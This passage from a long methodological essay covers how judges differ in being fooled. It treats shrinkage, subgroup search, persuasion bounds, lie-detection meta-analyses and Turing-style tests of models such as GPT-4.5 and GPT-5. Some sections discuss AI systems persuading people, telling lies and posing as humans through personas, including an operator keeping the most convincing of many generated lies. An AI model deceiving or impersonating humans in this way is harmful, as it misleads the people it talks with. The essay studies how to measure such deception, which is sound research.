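This treats each judge as having started with τ extra trials at the average rate. With panel B's values, the estimated rate is 64% for a judge fooled in all four trials and 15% for one fooled in none. For a judge fooled in all of 20 trials, it would be 88%. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls the estimates towards the mean, and the pull is strongest when there are few trials. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* explains the idea with patients. A doctor who knows nothing about how a new patient responds should rely on other patients' results, and one with a very long record of the patient can ignore them. Between these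 extremes, a weighted average of the patient's own results and other patients' results gives a better estimate than either alone.

Shrunken estimates are suitable for predicting how one judge will do next time, but not for calculating a tail average. With four trials, their standard deviation in panel B would be about 14 points, which understates the true spread as badly as the raw rates' 29 points overstates it. Researchers should calculate the tail average from the fitted distribution instead, though the result still depends on the shape they assume. A beta distribution with panel B's mean and variance has a tail average at one fifth of about 61%, which is too low for panel B's mix (70%) and too high for the population split between 10% and 50%. Only more trials per judge can show which shape is right.

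### Subgroups found by searching the data

Subgroup rates need only one trial per judge, but chance can also mislead researchers who choose a subgroup after seeing the results. Suppose 500 identical judges, each with a 30% chance of being fooled, take one trial each, and researchers divide them into 20 groups of 25 by age, region and so on. The highest of the 20 rates will be about 48% on average. Testing each of 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

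Medical journals and the US Food and Drug Administration deal with this by requiring researchers to register the subgroups of interest before a trial. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, object that this wastes much of what researchers record. In a review of 189 randomized trials in leading economics journals, they found that 40% reported at least one subgroup analysis. They propose a way to search for subgroups without fooling oneself:

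1. Split the participants at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a machine-learning model that predicts, from recorded traits, how strongly the treatment will affect each person.
3. Apply the model to the second part and sort those people into groups, for example five, from the least to the most affected according to the prediction.
4. Within each group, compare the treated people with the untreated ones. The differences are the *sorted group effects*.
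5. Repeat with many random splits (they used 250) and report the median results, so that nothing depends on one lucky split.

The second part of the data is essential because a prediction model can predict differences where none exist. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and a treatment that had no effect on anyone, a random forest, which is a standard method, predicted effects that varied from person to person. The check on the second part correctly found no evidence of variation. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) develops further statistical theory for results that combine many splits and applies it to sorted groups.

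Their main example is a campaign in the Indian state of Haryana that used small incentives, text-message reminders and local "ambassadors" to encourage childhood immunization. On average, about 2.8 more children per village completed the schedule each month because of the campaign. In the 20% of villages with the largest predicted effects, the increase was 13.2 (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 18.7). In the 20% with the smallest, immunizations fell by 8.0 (95% confidence interval −13.4 to −2.6). The villages that gained most had low immunization rates beforehand. The researchers suggest that in the others, incentives and mild social pressure may have undermined parents' own motivation. This attempt at persuasion therefore seems to have backfired in some villages, which the average effect concealed.

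Sorted group effects only approximate tail averages, because the groups depend on predictions. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) does not assume that the effects increase from one group to the next. If the recorded traits predict little, all the groups will look average, as the two cities did in panel B. Kallus also objects that errors in the predictions carry over into the estimated group effects.

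Searching for subgroups takes many participants, and so does measuring even those chosen in advance. With 1,000 judges and one trial each, a mean of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. For a subgroup with a fifth of the judges, the margin is 6.4 points. Reducing it to 2.8 would take 1,000 judges in the subgroup, or 5,000 in total. Researchers need far fewer judges if they recruit extra members of a group they have chosen in advance, then weight the results to get the overall mean.

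In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion were weakly and inconsistently related to how often the persuader succeeded within each of three experiments. When the researchers pooled the experiments, they found a clear but modest relationship, with the persuader's success rate rising 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in questionnaire score.

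### Why one exposure cannot identify who is persuadable

All these methods for judges' individual rates require repeated trials, but in a typical persuasion experiment each person either talks with the machine or doesn't. The results are then compatible with very different tail averages. In an example from Kallus, outcomes follow the same normal curve, with a standard deviation of 1, with or without a treatment, and the data can't show how each person's two possible outcomes are related. If they are the same, the treatment harms nobody. If they are unrelated, the worst-affected tenth lose about 2.5 on average, and if they are exact opposites, about 3.5.

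If researchers assume that a message never backfires, they can estimate the share of people it persuades. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, divide people into the unpersuadable, who won't adopt the view in any case, the already persuaded, who hold it without the message, and the persuadable, who adopt it only if they receive the message. In the earlier example, 30% of a comparison group endorsed a false claim and 36% did so after talking with a machine. With random assignment and no backfiring, 64% of people are unpersuadable, 30% were already persuaded and 6% are persuadable, though nobody can tell which individuals make up the 6%. The *persuasion rate*, which leaves out people who already agree, is 6/70, or about 9%.

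If the message can backfire, as the campaign in Haryana seems to have done, the persuasion rate in the example could be anywhere from 9% to 51% (36/70). *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) likewise finds that the range of possible values narrows to a single value when persuasion works in only one direction.

An upper limit can be informative if it is low. Jun and Lee reanalysed data on 56 televised election debates. Their outcome was whether people's stated voting intentions matched their eventual votes. Even without assuming that interview timing was as good as random, they found that the debates' persuasion rate was at most about 3%.

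Kallus showed that recorded traits can narrow the limits even without an assumption about backfiring. Without recorded traits, the machine in the example could have dissuaded as many as 30% of people. Suppose researchers had recorded a trait that divides the participants in half. In one half, 58% endorse the claim without the machine and 70% with it, and in the other half 2% do so in either case. The machine can then have dissuaded at most 30% of the first half, since everyone else there endorses the claim after the conversation, and at most 2% of the second. The overall limit falls to the average of the two, 16%.

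The spread of answers in the two groups also provides evidence. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* explains that a treatment with the same effect on everybody would leave the variance unchanged, so a difference in variance suggests that people respond differently. But equal variances do not prove that they respond alike. In the earlier case, one person in ten moves by 60 points on a 100-point scale. If the people who move have typical starting answers, this adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 60² = 324 to the variance. If they start 27 points below the average, it adds nothing, because they end up 27 points above the new average. They are quite likely to start low, since only somebody at 40 or below has room to move up by 60. With yes-or-no answers, comparing variances is useless because the mean already determines the variance.

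Unequal variances can have other causes. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* mentions participants who do not comply with the treatment, and *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* adds selective dropout and the properties of the measuring scale. The second paper recommends treating a difference in variance as a screening result and following it up with repeated measurements.

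The direct solution is to repeat both conditions in the same person. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, patients take four blood-pressure drugs one at a time and then repeat two of them. Without the repetition, researchers could not tell whether a patient did better on one drug because of the drug or the season. *Response heterogeneity* warns that such designs assume that each treatment wears off before the next begins, which may not be true of psychological therapy. The assumption is even less plausible for arguments, because people cannot unhear them.

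Persuasion researchers could instead use many unrelated claims and have the machine argue for a random half of them with each participant. This would measure a person's average susceptibility across topics, provided that one conversation does not make people more wary in the next. It would take many conversations. If people's true average effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a person's answers vary by 20 points from claim to claim for other reasons, eight argued and eight unargued claims per person would give a reliability of 0.5. A reliability of 0.8 would take 32 of each.

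### What "the effect of a conversation" means

Conversations make it harder to compare judges, because each judge helps to produce the thing being judged. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine that researchers randomly assign a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist defuses the rudeness and has a fairly civil exchange, while the troll insults the chatbot and the exchange gets steadily worse. The rudeness each person experiences therefore depends partly on their own behavior, even though the assignment was random.

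Fresh and Shin therefore distinguish several effects that researchers tend to confuse. Randomly assigning participants to chatbots identifies the effect of that assignment. It also identifies the effect of the chatbot's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses each message given the conversation so far, as long as the policy is the same for everyone. A chatbot that learns from earlier participants would violate this condition. Randomizing the opening message identifies its effect as well. But random assignment does not identify the effect of a later message, the whole conversation, or a feature of the conversation such as its length or tone, because these depend partly on the participant.

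The effect of the chatbot's policy is often what matters in a safety test, since companies release chatbots rather than transcripts. Researchers can also compare that effect between subgroups of judges if they recorded the relevant traits beforehand. If people who talked for longer changed their minds more, that does not show that long conversations are more persuasive, since those people may have been more open to persuasion from the start. Researchers also cannot fully separate a judge's gullibility from the effect of an unusually convincing conversation, because each judge has a different conversation.

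To study what happens within a conversation, Fresh and Shin suggest randomizing the chatbot's next message at chosen points. This measures that message's effect only at those points. Researchers could also restrict both sides to a menu of replies so that the same exchanges recur, though the conversations would be somewhat less realistic.

### The minimum design for each summary

When the total number of trials is fixed, testing more judges means giving each one fewer trials. With 400 trials and panel B's mix, the standard error of the mean is 2.3 points for 400 judges with one trial each, 2.9 points for 100 judges with four trials each, and 4.9 points for 20 judges with 20 trials each. A study designed only to measure the mean should therefore test as many judges as possible, with one trial each.

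| Summary | Trials per judge | Stimuli | Recorded traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fooling rate | One | A varied sample | Only for reweighting to another population |
| Subgroup rate | One | The same range for every group | The trait that defines the group, chosen in advance |
| True variance between judges | At least two | Each shown to several judges | None |
| Tail average | About 17, for a reliability of 0.8 with panel B's mix | Each shown to several judges | None |
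| Most easily fooled judge | About 80 fresh trials after selection, for a margin of 10 points | Many, so that none repeats for that judge | None |
| Most discerning judge | Many with machines or lies, and as many with humans or truths | Many of both kinds | None |
| Mean persuasion effect | One, with a comparison group | Several claims | None |
| Tail average of persuasion effects | Dozens of claims, half of them unargued | Unrelated claims | With one exposure per person, as many as possible, and then only for limits |

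Assessing an individual judge takes far more verdicts than the handful per judge in recent Turing tests, but researchers do not have to test everybody so thoroughly. With 100 judges and panel B's mix, they could give everyone four trials and then give 20 more to each judge whom the machine fooled at least twice. About 33 judges would get the extra trials, including 18 of the 20 easily fooled ones. The study would take about 1,060 trials, compared with 2,400 if every judge took all 24.

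## Lie-detection experiments

The largest body of data on how judges differ comes from experiments on human liars. Researchers record people, known as senders, telling lies and truths, and ask judges to say which is which. Each judge usually assesses several lies and truths, so researchers can distinguish judges who are poor at telling them apart from those who tend to believe people.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed 4,435 senders. It included only experiments where people judged strangers in real time, without training or technical aids. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so the average fooling rate was 53%. These pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.2, half that of the people who tried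 to tell GPT-4 from humans in Jones and Bergen's two-party test.

Bond and DePaulo also report a *d* of roughly 0.40, which sounds better but is a different quantity. It is the judges' average advantage over guessing, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. Much of that standard deviation comes from luck, so a longer test would give a higher *d* even if nobody's judgment improved.

### Differences in ability and in trust

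In 2008 Bond and DePaulo studied how judges differ, using 247 samples from 142 laboratory studies with 19,801 judges. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes their method as estimating how widely scores would range on an infinitely long test. On a test of n statements, luck spreads the scores of identical judges by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Bond and DePaulo therefore fitted a line relating each sample's standard deviation to 1/√n. The line's value where 1/√n reaches zero is the spread that luck can't explain. For the ability to detect lies, that spread was less than one percentage point.

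In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) used the same lines to predict the spread for a test with 117 judges and 18 statements. The table compares their predictions with the spread expected from luck alone if judges are right 54% of the time and answer "true" 57% of the time. The last column subtracts one variance from the other, as in the previous section, so it is only a rough estimate.

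| Standard deviation, in percentage points | Predicted | Luck alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy | 11.6 | 11.7 | about 0 |
| How often each judge answers "true" | 12.8 | 11.7 | about 5 |
| How accurately judges classify each sender | 9.8 | 4.6 | about 9 |
| How often judges believe each sender | 13.7 | 4.6 | about 13 |

If judges' true accuracy follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the least accurate fifth are right about 53% of the time. This tail average is almost the same as the mean, so researchers lose very little by reporting only the mean.

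Two other results support this. The best individual score in the 2008 data was about 75%, no higher than the best score guessing would have produced. Also, judges who recognized more lies tended to recognize slightly fewer truths (a correlation of −0.09). This is expected if judges differ mainly in trust, because a trusting judge gets more truths right and more lies wrong. Differences in skill would have made the correlation positive.

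Law and colleagues wondered whether the words were distracting judges from voices and faces, and so hiding real differences in skill. They asked 123 English speakers to judge 12 recordings of people speaking German, and in a second experiment 117 German speakers judged 18. The English speakers were right 45% of the time, significantly worse than guessing, and the German speakers were right 56% of the time. The reliability of the judges' accuracy scores was 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second. The English speakers also took tests of intelligence, hearing, emotion recognition and personality, none of which predicted accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

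The scores for the recordings were far more reliable, at 0.94 and 0.97. But that comparison is unfair to the judges, because each recording's score averages more than a hundred verdicts and each judge's averages only 12 or 18. The Spearman–Brown formula converts a reliability R based on k verdicts into the reliability of a single verdict:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

This gives 0.11 and 0.22 for the recordings and 0.014 and 0.002 for the judges, so the gap remains large. Even at the judges' higher value of 0.014, researchers would need about 270 statements per judge to measure ability with a reliability of 0.8.

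Judges' readiness to answer "true" was not a stable trait in these short tests either. Its reliability was negative in the first experiment, which in practice means zero, and 0.29 in the second. Using a much larger dataset, Bond and DePaulo estimated a reliability of 0.43 for this readiness and 0.13 for ability.

### Bad liars or bad lies

Law and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the sender than on the judge. However, in most experiments of this kind, each sender provides only one or two statements, so researchers cannot tell whether a sender is a bad liar or just told one bad lie. In the first German experiment, only one sender provided both a lie and a truth.

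*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* separates the effect of the sender from that of the message by using several messages from each sender, with more than 45,000 judgments in total. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, mostly because some were lies and others were truths. Senders did not differ in how accurately they were judged. Differences between judges explained less than 0.01% of the variance in accuracy, but 12% of the variance in whether the verdict was "lie" or "truth" and 46% of the variance in confidence.

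Some people look more honest than others, but this need not make their lies and truths easier to tell apart. If judges believe one sender 75% of the time and a more nervous sender 40% of the time, whether or not the sender is lying, they will be right about 75% of the first sender's truths and 25% of the lies. For the nervous sender, the figures are 40% and 60%. With equal numbers of lies and truths, accuracy is 50% for both senders. But an experiment that recorded only one truth from the first sender and one lie from the second would make both seem easy to read, and the opposite choice would make both seem hard to read.

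In a round-robin experiment, in which participants acted as both senders and judges, researchers found more variation between senders than between judges, and a hint that one person was an unusually transparent liar. They found no support for a general deception ability that makes good liars also good at catching lies. *Deceptively simple*, which discusses that idea, criticizes journal articles for usually describing their recorded lies only briefly and rarely publishing examples. This makes it hard to know whether a high fooling rate is due to gullible judges or convincing lies.

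How much judges differ in trust is still uncertain. If the 12% refers to single yes-or-no verdicts, it implies a standard deviation of about 17 points in how often judges answer "true", more than three times the rough estimate in the table above. By either estimate, judges differ much more in trust than in ability.

### The dispute over lie-detection "wizards"

The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman argued that a few people are exceptionally good at detecting lies. With Mark Frank, they reported in *A Few Can Catch a Liar* (1999) that two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at judging whether people on videotape were lying about their opinions. O'Sullivan and Ekman then searched for outstanding individuals, whom they called "truth wizards". They tested more than 12,000 people and found 29, according to *Human Behavior and Deception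 Detection* by Frank, O'Sullivan and Menasco.

About a third of the wizards did very well on all three tests. Another third, nearly all of them therapists, did well on two tests but not on the one about stealing money. The rest, who worked in law enforcement, did well on the stealing test but not on the one about feelings. O'Sullivan took this pattern as a sign of professional expertise.

Bond and Uysal (2007), in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"*, objected that chance could explain the results. Suppose, as an invented example, that 12,000 identical judges each have a 54% chance of being right about any statement and take a test of ten statements. About 240 of them will get at least nine right by luck. If those 240 take two more such tests, about 41 will get eight or more right on at least one, and about two will do so on both. If every judge instead has a 60% chance of being right, about 16 will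 reach these scores on all three tests. So finding 29 wizards proves little by itself. Even the ten or so who did well on every test are remarkable only if the people tested were, on average, no better than the usual 54%.

O'Sullivan replied that Bond and Uysal had criticized a chapter about the early stages of a research programme. She also told Science News that there are significant differences in accuracy "if you pick your subjects appropriately". Bond and DePaulo (2008) answered her criticism of their meta-analysis in a reply also titled *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*. When Charles Bond separately criticized two of the earlier accuracy studies, Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank responded in *Scoring and reporting* that he had relied on "a tortured re-interpretation" of a manuscript that he cited without their permission.

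O'Sullivan's side had a reasonable point about the kinds of lies researchers use. *Police lie detection accuracy* (O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues, 2009) compared 31 police groups in eight countries and found that those who judged high-stakes lies were significantly more accurate than those who judged low-stakes ones. But a group can do well without having any exceptional members. In Science News' *Deception Detection*, the psychologist Aldert Vrij describes giving 35 police officers four tests based on interviews with liars and truth tellers. They were right 70% of the time overall, but none was consistently good or bad.

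The best evidence for wizards comes from retesting. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. Two correctional officers were more than 80% accurate in the first assessment and 90% accurate in the second. If their first scores had been luck, their second scores should have fallen back towards the average. The officers also had high sensitivity and no marked response bias, so they were not simply suspicious.

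The existence of such people would only slightly contradict the 2008 meta-analysis. If 29 people in 12,000 were right 84% of the time and everybody else 54%, the standard deviation in ability would be only about 1.5 percentage points. They would barely change an estimate of how many people a liar fools, but even one of them would refute a claim that nobody can detect the lies.

### The cost of suspicion

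If judges have nearly the same sensitivity, the most easily fooled tend to be the most trusting. They believe more lies but also wrongly accuse fewer honest speakers. The table shows an example in which every judge has a d′ of 0.2 and the standard deviation in how often judges answer "true" is 10 points, which is between the two estimates above.

| | Most trusting fifth | Average judge | Most suspicious fifth |
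|---|---|---|---|
| Lies believed | 67% | 53% | 39% |
| Truths doubted | 26% | 39% | 53% |
| Mistakes per 100 statements, if 50 are lies | 47 | 46 | 46 |
| Mistakes per 100 statements, if 10 are lies | 30 | 40 | 52 |

When half the statements are lies, trusting and suspicious judges make about the same number of mistakes. But when only a tenth are lies, which may be closer to ordinary conversation, the most easily fooled judges make far fewer mistakes than the other judges.

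Trust is not always the better policy. In the last row, a judge who moved from the trusting fifth to the suspicious fifth would wrongly doubt nearly nine more honest statements for every extra lie caught. That could be worthwhile if believing a lie means losing one's savings and doubting a truth means making one more phone call, but not for a doctor listening to patients describe their pain. The balance also depends on the source, since lies may well outnumber truths among unsolicited investment offers.

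Bond and DePaulo (2006) argue that people imagine liars as anxious and ashamed, and so disbelieve anyone who looks that way. In their 2008 analysis, judges were more likely to believe liars who seemed credible than truth tellers who did not. Judges who become more suspicious without becoming more perceptive will therefore direct most of their extra accusations at people who look nervous, including honest ones.

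### Lies told by AI systems

No experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to have applied this design to AI systems, with each judge classifying many true and false statements from the same system. How far the results carry over to AI systems must therefore be inferred.

Low average accuracy probably does carry over to written lies about things the reader cannot check. Text gives the reader no nervous voice or face to judge by, although Bond and DePaulo found that people detect lies better when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see the speaker, so the words or the voice must help somewhat. It is less clear whether the people who are trusting in these experiments would also trust a chatbot. Someone who believes most strangers may be wary of chatbots, and someone who distrusts salespeople may trust a chatbot because it seems like a neutral reference work.

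The finding that judges hardly differ in ability is the least safe to apply outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, senders usually talk about their own feelings, opinions or actions, and judges have only the statement and its delivery to go on. Elsewhere, as Frank and colleagues note, the surrounding facts expose most lies. A pharmacist or an accountant may immediately recognize an AI system's false claim about a drug or a tax rule, and other people can look it up if they think to do so. Differences in knowledge and in the habit of checking could make judges' sensitivity vary far more than it does with videotaped strangers.

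Differences between messages could matter even more for AI than for human liars, because an AI system can produce many versions of a lie and an operator can keep the one that works best. Suppose lies fool 53% of judges on average, with a standard deviation of 13 points, the same as for senders in the first table. The most convincing of 20 lies would fool about 77% of average judges. In the second table, an ordinary lie fools 67% of the most trusting fifth of judges, so an attacker would gain more by choosing the best lie than by choosing the most trusting victims.

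## Turing-style tests and the recognition of machine-written text

Lie-detection experiments suggest that judges differ a good deal in trust and hardly at all in ability. It is harder to tell whether this also holds for people trying to recognize an AI system, because most Turing-style tests collect very few verdicts from each judge, and the best-known ones use a format in which a judge's trust can't affect the result.

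### One machine, two populations

Jones and Bergen first described their three-party test in a 2025 preprint. When GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person, judges picked it as the human over a real person in 73% of games. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version, also includes an experiment with longer conversations. The original 1,023 games involved 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific, and all judges compared a machine with a human from their own group.

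The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human. Llama is an openly available model from Meta, and ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The "persona" prompt describes the introverted young person. The "minimal" prompt gives background information but no character to play.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
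|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama, minimal | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Every machine did better with the online workers. Across all five-minute games, undergraduates picked the human 61% of the time and online workers 47%. The gap between the groups for GPT-4.5 with the persona could easily be due to chance, but the 20-point gap for Llama with the persona is about three standard errors. Llama's overall rate of 56% therefore describes neither group well.

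Students may have done better than the online workers without being better judges. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use what they had in common, such as the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. In a three-party test the fooling rate also depends on the human competitor, and students may have been more convincing to other students. The students' choice of questions doesn't explain much, because although they asked more about logic and mathematics, they did better with nearly every type of question.

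No trait predicted accuracy in both populations. Among the online workers, accuracy was related to gender, the number of games played and how intelligent the judge thought AI was. Among the students, it was related only to how accurate they thought they had been. Age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not predict accuracy in either group. Jones and Bergen conclude that the ability to recognize AI is fairly uniform across the population.

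The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because each participant judged at most four games. If judges' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, scores from four games would have a reliability of only about 0.15. A trait that correlated 0.5 with true accuracy would then reach statistical significance in both populations less than half the time. The difference between the populations also shows that people can differ in ways the questionnaire missed.

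The 15-minute experiment used 205 new online workers, and GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, and again no demographic trait predicted accuracy, although each judge played only two games. Llama and ELIZA each scored about 10 points lower than they had with online workers in the five-minute games. Either drop could be chance, but together they are weak evidence that extra time helps judges a little. It did not help them enough to identify either modern model.

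### What the three-party format hides

Since no judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona twice, nobody can estimate how often it would fool a particular judge. The published verdicts could still show whether different machines tend to fool the same people. If the judges in each population were all alike, about 31% of the students (0.69 × 0.45) and 49% of the online workers would mistake both GPT-4.5 and Llama, each with the persona, for humans. Higher figures would suggest lasting differences between judges. An analyst would have to make this comparison within each population, since pooling the two would raise the overlap above the expected figure even if the judges within each were identical.

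The three-party format also hides differences in trust, since every judge says "human" exactly once per test. For example, two judges might have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 0.4, but differ in trust. Meeting humans and machines one at a time, the trusting judge calls 80% of humans and 67% of machines "human", while the suspicious judge calls 40% of humans and 26% of machines "human". In a three-party test, the machine would fool each of them 39% of the time.

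A judge's level of trust has almost no effect on the result of a three-party test, though other biases can still affect it, such as always picking the partner on the left or the one who writes more casually. The test is therefore a good way to compare machines but a poor way to find vulnerable people, because someone who meets a stranger online usually has no human alternative to compare with the stranger.

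### ELIZA as a floor

ELIZA fooled judges in 23% of the five-minute games. It mostly matches keywords and rearranges the user's words, so 23% is plausibly about the rate at which people would choose almost any machine as the human. GPT-4o with the minimal prompt did no better, at 21%, so its rate may be weak evidence about GPT-4o itself.

One possible reason for the floor is inattention. Suppose attentive judges always recognized ELIZA and the others guessed. About 46% of verdicts would have been guesses, half of them right. But guessing would have pulled GPT-4.5's rate towards 50%, so attentive judges would have had to choose GPT-4.5 as the human about 93% of the time to produce the observed 73%. That seems too high for inattention to be the whole explanation.

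Some judges said they chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Their comments suggest that they were paying attention but had an outdated or incomplete idea of how machines talk.

The difference between inattention and mistaken expectations matters to anybody looking for the most easily fooled judges. Inattentive participants would often be fooled by weak machines, so they would be overrepresented in that group, although they might be careful when their own money was at stake. People with mistaken expectations would probably still have them outside the study.

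*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) takes ELIZA's success as a sign that the experiment was badly designed. In its "enhanced" test, judges had to pass a short quiz before talking to a human and a machine for five minutes, and both the judge and the human partner earned a bonus if the judge was right. Judges were right in 27 of 29 games (93%) against a model without special instructions, and in 22 of 31 (71%) against the same model with a human persona. In a "simple" version, with a single two-minute chat and no bonus, accuracy was 68% without the persona and 44% with it.

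The comparison changes length, format and incentives at once. In the simple version, the partner was always a machine, so a judge who said "AI" every time would have scored 100%. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny by current standards, so the results do not show that a quiz and a bonus would have helped judges detect GPT-4.5.

Rahimov and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender in either version. But with only 60 judges in the enhanced test, they would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 28 points between two groups of equal size. Their conclusion lists age among the influences on judges' ability, but their tests do not support this.

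### A shared mistake in Finland

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that Finnish judges would recognize ChatGPT 5.2, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. They asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as human instead of writing a persona themselves. They also told it to match the length of the human's answers.

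The prediction failed. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly at the end, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

Segersven and Henttonen also recorded a verdict after each question, which gives a rare look at differences between judges. They scored each verdict 1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if undecided, then averaged each judge's scores. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.53. With about five verdicts per judge, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.42 if the verdicts were independent. The extra variation need not come from differences in skill, because each judge faced the same two partners throughout, and a judge who had settled on the wrong partner was likely to choose that partner again.

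The judges didn't expect the model to write colloquial Finnish well, but it did, and this was the common source of their errors. Sixteen judges mentioned colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, in 23 verdicts altogether, of which 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

A mistake of this kind makes the average misleading, and a larger panel can't fix this because most members would be using the same bad clue. A majority vote would be less accurate than a typical member. A judge's fooling rate may also depend on what the judge believes about AI, and could change quickly once the judge learns that the belief is wrong.

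### Judges who only read the conversation

People often read exchanges between strangers and machines without taking part, for example on social media. Experiments that imitate this by having judges read transcripts are also useful for comparing judges, because one person can read dozens of transcripts in the time a few live games take.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 109 students 50 transcripts each from an earlier two-party test. The students were right 48.6% of the time, while the judges who had held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time. But the original judges had come from social media, so the gap might have come from a difference between the two populations. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones removed this problem by drawing both groups from the same student population at the same time. Readers were then right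 60% of the time and live judges 64%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Choosing the questions seems to have helped the live judges very little.

Neither experiment found that knowledge of language models or experience with them predicted accuracy. These null results deserve more weight than those from the live games, because 50 verdicts per person would give a reliability of about 0.7 if true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. But they apply to students and are little evidence about retired people or people who have never used a chatbot.

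The readers in *Judging the Judges* also agreed with one another far more than with the truth. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two readers of the same transcript scored 0.54. The published accuracy rates imply a score of about 0.2 for agreement between readers and the truth. As in lie detection, a verdict seems to depend heavily on the message. One GPT-4o persona wrote informally and made spelling mistakes, and readers judged it to be human 84% of the time, more often than they did real humans.

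### Information in the text and information that judges extract

A judge may fail because the machine's text is indistinguishable from a human's, or because the judge overlooks or misreads the clues. The fooling rate does not show which happened. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separately measured the information about the source in the text, which they call *encoding*, and the judge's use of it, which they call *readout*.

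Their texts were answers to questions about eight short stories, in which a character might lie, joke or misunderstand somebody. They kept only correct answers so judges could not catch the machine by its mistakes. Each judge read a story with one human answer and one AI answer, and tried to identify either the human's answer or the AI's. The 3,824 human judges gave one verdict each, 1,904 on answers from GPT-4 and 1,920 on answers from GPT-5.

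To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues described every answer by 12 features, such as its length, punctuation, typing errors and repetition. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted from these features which answer in a pair was the human's. To measure readout, they fitted another regression to the same features, but this time to predict what the judges chose. Each regression gives every feature a weight. If the encoding weights form a list w and the readout weights a list r, the *alignment* between them is

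alignment = Σ wₖrₖ / (√Σ wₖ² × √Σ rₖ²)

where k runs over the features. An alignment of 1 means that judges used the clues in the right direction and the right proportions. It is 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if judges read every clue backwards.

| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the regression on the text | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| Judges' d′ when looking for the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
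| Judges' d′ when looking for the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Alignment when looking for the AI's answer | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Alignment when looking for the human's answer | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Judges' share of correct choices fell from roughly 77% to 66% when they were looking for the AI and from 72% to 56% when they were looking for the human. These percentages are converted from d′ and are approximate, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ from a few verdicts at a time. The information in the text fell much less, and simple features were still enough to identify GPT-5's answers more than nine times out of ten.

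GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's, and judges learned or guessed that long answers came from machines. GPT-5's answers were not reliably longer, but judges still relied partly on length. They made too little use of GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typing errors, which were now the most useful clues.

Judges here also did better when asked to find the AI's answer than when asked to find the human's, although with exactly two answers, finding one identifies the other. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to find the human, so those judges might have done somewhat better if asked to find the machine.

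People who used a chatbot at least a few times a week did better than other judges in only one of the four conditions, when they were asked to find GPT-5's answer. They did no better when asked to find the human's answer instead, or with GPT-4 under either instruction. One result in four could be luck, but in that condition frequent users also gave more weight to punctuation and typing errors and didn't rely on length in the old way, as one would expect if they had learned from experience. Because each judge gave only one verdict, the experiment can't show how much individuals differ within these groups.

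GPT-5 itself was a much better judge than the humans, with a d′ of about 2 under both instructions. GPT-4 had been a poor judge. When instructed to find the human's answer, it wrongly treated length as a sign of a human writer and scored a d′ of −1.11.

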